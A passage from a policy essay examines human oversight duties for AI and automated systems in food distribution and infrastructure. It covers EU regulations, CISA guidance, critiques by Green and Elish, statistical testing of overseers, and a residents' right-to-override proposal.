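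The same software would become high-risk if it also assigned picking jobs based on each worker's past speed, because Annex III covers AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour. The distributor would then need an overseer because of the software's effect on the pickers, not because of any risk to babies.

### Machinery and resilience law

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is more specific than Article 14 about what a person must be able to do. A machine with self-evolving controls must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Autonomous mobile machines, such as farm robots and driverless warehouse trucks, need a *supervisory function* where relevant. This lets someone remotely see what the machine is doing, stop or restart it, and move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

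That last rule is a fail-safe for the oversight itself, but it does not limit how many machines one person supervises. A fleet of robots could therefore overwhelm its supervisor, as the taxis did in San Francisco. The regulation is also about the safety of people near the machine, so it does not protect the lettuce left in the field when a harvesting robot stops.

Two directives from 2022 concern the supply of food. NIS2 (2022/2555), on cybersecurity, covers medium-sized and large businesses in food wholesaling and industrial food production. These businesses must have backups and plans for disaster recovery and crisis management. After a significant incident, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours and report more fully within 72 hours. A European company similar to Asahi or UNFI would have these duties.

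The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (2022/2557) covers other hazards too, such as floods and sabotage, but only for companies that a government designates. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to designate them. A designated company must assess its risks and plan how to keep operating and recover, including by identifying alternative supply chains. The directive's food entry, which Val quotes, covers only businesses "engaged exclusively in logistics and wholesale distribution and large scale industrial production and processing". A supermarket chain with its own warehouses might not be covered because it also runs shops.

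Neither directive names retail shops, which may help explain why the head of France's cybersecurity agency told the Senate that the agency could not impose rules on supermarkets' refrigeration connections. Neither requires distributors to be able to ship food by hand. But a regulator checking a continuity plan could learn more by asking how many pallets staff moved using paper records in their last drill than by reading the plan.

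### The American guidance on industrial AI

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies issued voluntary guidance on AI in industrial control systems. It applies to dairies and cold stores as well as power stations.

| | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | CISA and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding once the rules apply | Voluntary |
| Coverage | High-risk systems | Any AI in industrial control |
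| Human decisions | The overseer can override the system | People stay responsible for safety, and language models should not make safety decisions |
| When the AI fails | It halts in a safe state | Conventional automation or manual control takes over |
| Skills | Overseers need competence and training | Operators should also guard against losing manual skills |

The American advice on failure is better suited to food because it specifies what should run the process after the AI stops. A European supermarket could write this advice into its contracts with refrigeration suppliers now. But voluntary guidance can go unheeded. In France, official advice had warned for twelve years before the attacks against putting industrial controllers on the internet.

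### Whether the duty asks too much of people

In his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people cannot do what most of these policies require, such as noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes. The policies can then make things worse, because a promise of oversight gives a flawed system legitimacy and lets an agency answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the person in charge of it.

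Green wrote about government decisions on matters such as bail and benefits, but the argument also applies to a cold store. A company might buy a worse controller, or leave out the cut-out, because someone is watching the screen. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about Article 14 and says there is no evidence that oversight works. That goes too far, since people improved on the AI in the tasks they were better at, and a human check stopped the sale of MacBooks for $5. The evidence is against relying on oversight everywhere, and Article 14 is only one of several requirements, alongside rules on risk management, accuracy and robustness.

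Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that after an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even when the operator had little control. In her account, this protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The Tempe crash fits this pattern well, because only the operator faced criminal charges, although Uber had weakened the car's safeguards.

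Article 26 could make this worse by giving every high-risk system an overseer whom a company can blame. But the Act places its duties on companies, so if an overseer was responsible for forty stores and had no authority to call a contractor, an investigator could use Article 26 against the employer. Val explains that EU product liability law also lets individuals claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving negligence. Only natural persons have this right, so a shop cannot use it to recover the value of its spoiled stock.

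### Testing whether oversight works

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the planned oversight works, and the public could then reject the plan. The AI Act does not go that far, but it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a provider that has never tested the oversight has little basis for claiming that it is effective.

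*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. Assessors can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been trained, but they need an experiment to find out whether the overseer presses the button in time.

Such an experiment needs many trials. If an overseer catches every one of $n$ planted faults, the highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence is roughly

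$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

A year of weekly tests without a miss therefore shows only that the overseer misses fewer than about 6% of faults. To show a rate below 1%, the company would need about 300 such tests, or nearly six years at one a week. A provider with many customers could pool their results and reach that number much sooner, although a good average could hide one store where nobody responds. The tests must also include nights and weekends, when the attackers struck.

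A regulator could also require different oversight for different tasks, which would partly answer Green's point that people cannot do everything. Sharma and Pursiainen propose that one system switch between their four modes or use several at once. For example, a utility's AI might need approval to reconnect a district after a failure, but not to balance loads. Sharma and Pursiainen also want designers to verify that control can pass to a person in time. They have not tested their scheme, which is a set of ideal types, and its entry for food covers field robots but not cold stores or stock software.

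### A right to override for residents

Article 14 gives the power to intervene to whoever the deployer appoints. The people who depend on a system get no such power. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes to change this for power grids, public buildings and traffic lights, with three kinds of pause:

| Who can pause the system | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|
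| The engineer on duty | Immediate danger | Up to 4 hours |
| A designated city official | Unfairness, poor access or poor service beyond agreed limits | Up to 72 hours |
| A board that includes residents | Serious and lasting harm | Up to 30 days |

During a pause, the service keeps running under a simpler fallback that engineers have tested in advance, such as fixed timings for traffic lights.

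One of the triggers is a measure of unfairness:

$$D = \frac{\text{share of a group's need that goes unmet}}{\text{share of everyone else's need that goes unmet}}.$$

Mushkani suggests stepping in when $D$ reaches 1.2. In a simulated power shortage, the original controller gave customers with medical or accessibility needs a $D$ of 5.61. The fallback cut it to 0.69 without increasing the total shortage of 76.5 megawatt-hours. In a simulated street grid, pedestrians' median wait fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the average vehicle lost 6 seconds.

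These results come from synthetic data, and the power-grid comparison is biased toward the proposal because the original controller was built to disadvantage the vulnerable group and the fallback to enforce a limit on $D$. The simulation shows that a fairer rule need not deepen a shortage, but it does not show that a real board would step in at the right time.

The proposal does not cover food, but it would suit stock allocation. Suppose small shops order 200 pallets and receive 100, while large shops order 800 and receive 600. Half of the small shops' need goes unmet, compared with a quarter of the large shops', so $D$ is 2. If both groups were cut by 30% instead, the small shops would get 140 of the same 700 pallets and the large shops 560. The fallback should exempt essentials such as infant formula, much as Mushkani's exempts clinics from power cuts.

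Fresh food that must leave within three days cannot wait for a board to meet. The distributor would have to let the measure trigger the equal cuts automatically, and the board could then decide whether to keep them.
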